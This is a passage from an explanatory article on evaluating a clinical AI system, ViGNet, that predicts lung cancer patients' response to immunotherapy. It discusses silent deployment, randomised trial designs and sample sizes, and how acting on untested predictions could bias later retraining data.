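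The next step is to run the software on new patients without showing its predictions to their doctors, and later compare the predictions with the patients' outcomes. Stored datasets tend to contain patients with complete records, but this kind of silent test includes every new patient, so it exposes practical problems such as missing slides, late laboratory results and failed uploads.

If a hospital ran ViGNet silently on 500 new patients and 42% had a usable gene expression profile, as at the Institut Curie, ViGNet could make predictions for about 210 of them. If a quarter of those 210 responded and the AUC was again 0.8255, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.75 to 0.90. That would be a respectable result, but doctors would also need to know that the model could not help the other 290 patients.

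The same test would show how many alerts the "monitoring sentinel" raises and how many are false. But if the software picks up what looks like a dangerous lung inflammation, the researchers can't ethically just watch to see whether it was right. They need to decide beforehand which alerts will go to the care team even during the test.

### A randomised trial

Only a trial that compares care with the system to care without it can show whether patients benefit. The most important outcomes would be survival, quality of life and serious side effects. If the same doctors treated both groups, they might apply what they had learned from the system to patients in the other group. Randomising whole hospitals avoids this. The PRO-TECT trial of symptom reporting similarly randomised whole cancer practices.

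Such a trial could easily be too small, because the predictions can only help patients whose treatment changes. Suppose 40% of patients survive for two years under usual care, and the system changes the treatment of one patient in five, raising those patients' chance of surviving to 50%. That would be a large effect, but survival across all patients would rise only to 42%. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 19,000 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a trial that randomised hospitals would need more.

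A cheaper trial would run the system on everyone but randomise only the patients for whom it disagrees with the doctor's plan. Half would get the doctor's choice and half the system's. The difference in this group is the full 10 points, so about 770 patients would be enough, and finding them would mean screening about 3,850. This design is ethical only if both treatments are reasonable for the patient. The choice between immunotherapy alone and immunotherapy with chemotherapy would often meet that condition, but PolyU's team would first have to build a model that compares the two.

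### Faster and better decisions?

Chan says the system "helps to shorten diagnosis and assessment times". That is plausible for the shared record, but ViGNet could slow decisions, because a laboratory may need a week or more to produce a gene expression profile. A patient with a fast-growing tumour might do better to start treatment at once than to wait for a somewhat better prediction.

The second claim needs the randomised trial, or at least evidence from completed trials that patients with high ViGNet scores gain more from immunotherapy than from chemotherapy, because even a very high AUC can't support that claim.

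### The case for starting early

PolyU's team could reply that this sequence would take most of a decade, and that no model can improve without data from real patients. Treatments would change during that time, so a model that was accurate at the start might be out of date by the end. PolyU expects data from clinical use to improve treatment plans, and collecting data through studies instead can be slow, as APOLLO11's 221 prospective patients show. Doctors already choose treatments using PD-L1, a weak guide, so waiting has drawbacks for patients too.

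These are good arguments for installing the software early, but not for showing doctors its predictions. Acting on the predictions would damage the data the team hopes to collect. In the earlier example of 400 patients, the model flagged 250 as non-responders, but 25 of them would have responded. If doctors withheld the drug from all 250, nobody would find out about those 25. The hospital would have results only for the 150 treated patients, and a model retrained on those results could keep making the same mistakes.

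PolyU could instead introduce the parts of the system separately. Randomised trials already support symptom reporting, so hospitals could start using the shared record and the symptom log soon if nurses have time to respond. ViGNet could run silently alongside them from the first day. The team would get its real-world data, including the outcomes of patients for whom the model was wrong, and no patient would lose a useful drug because of an untested prediction.
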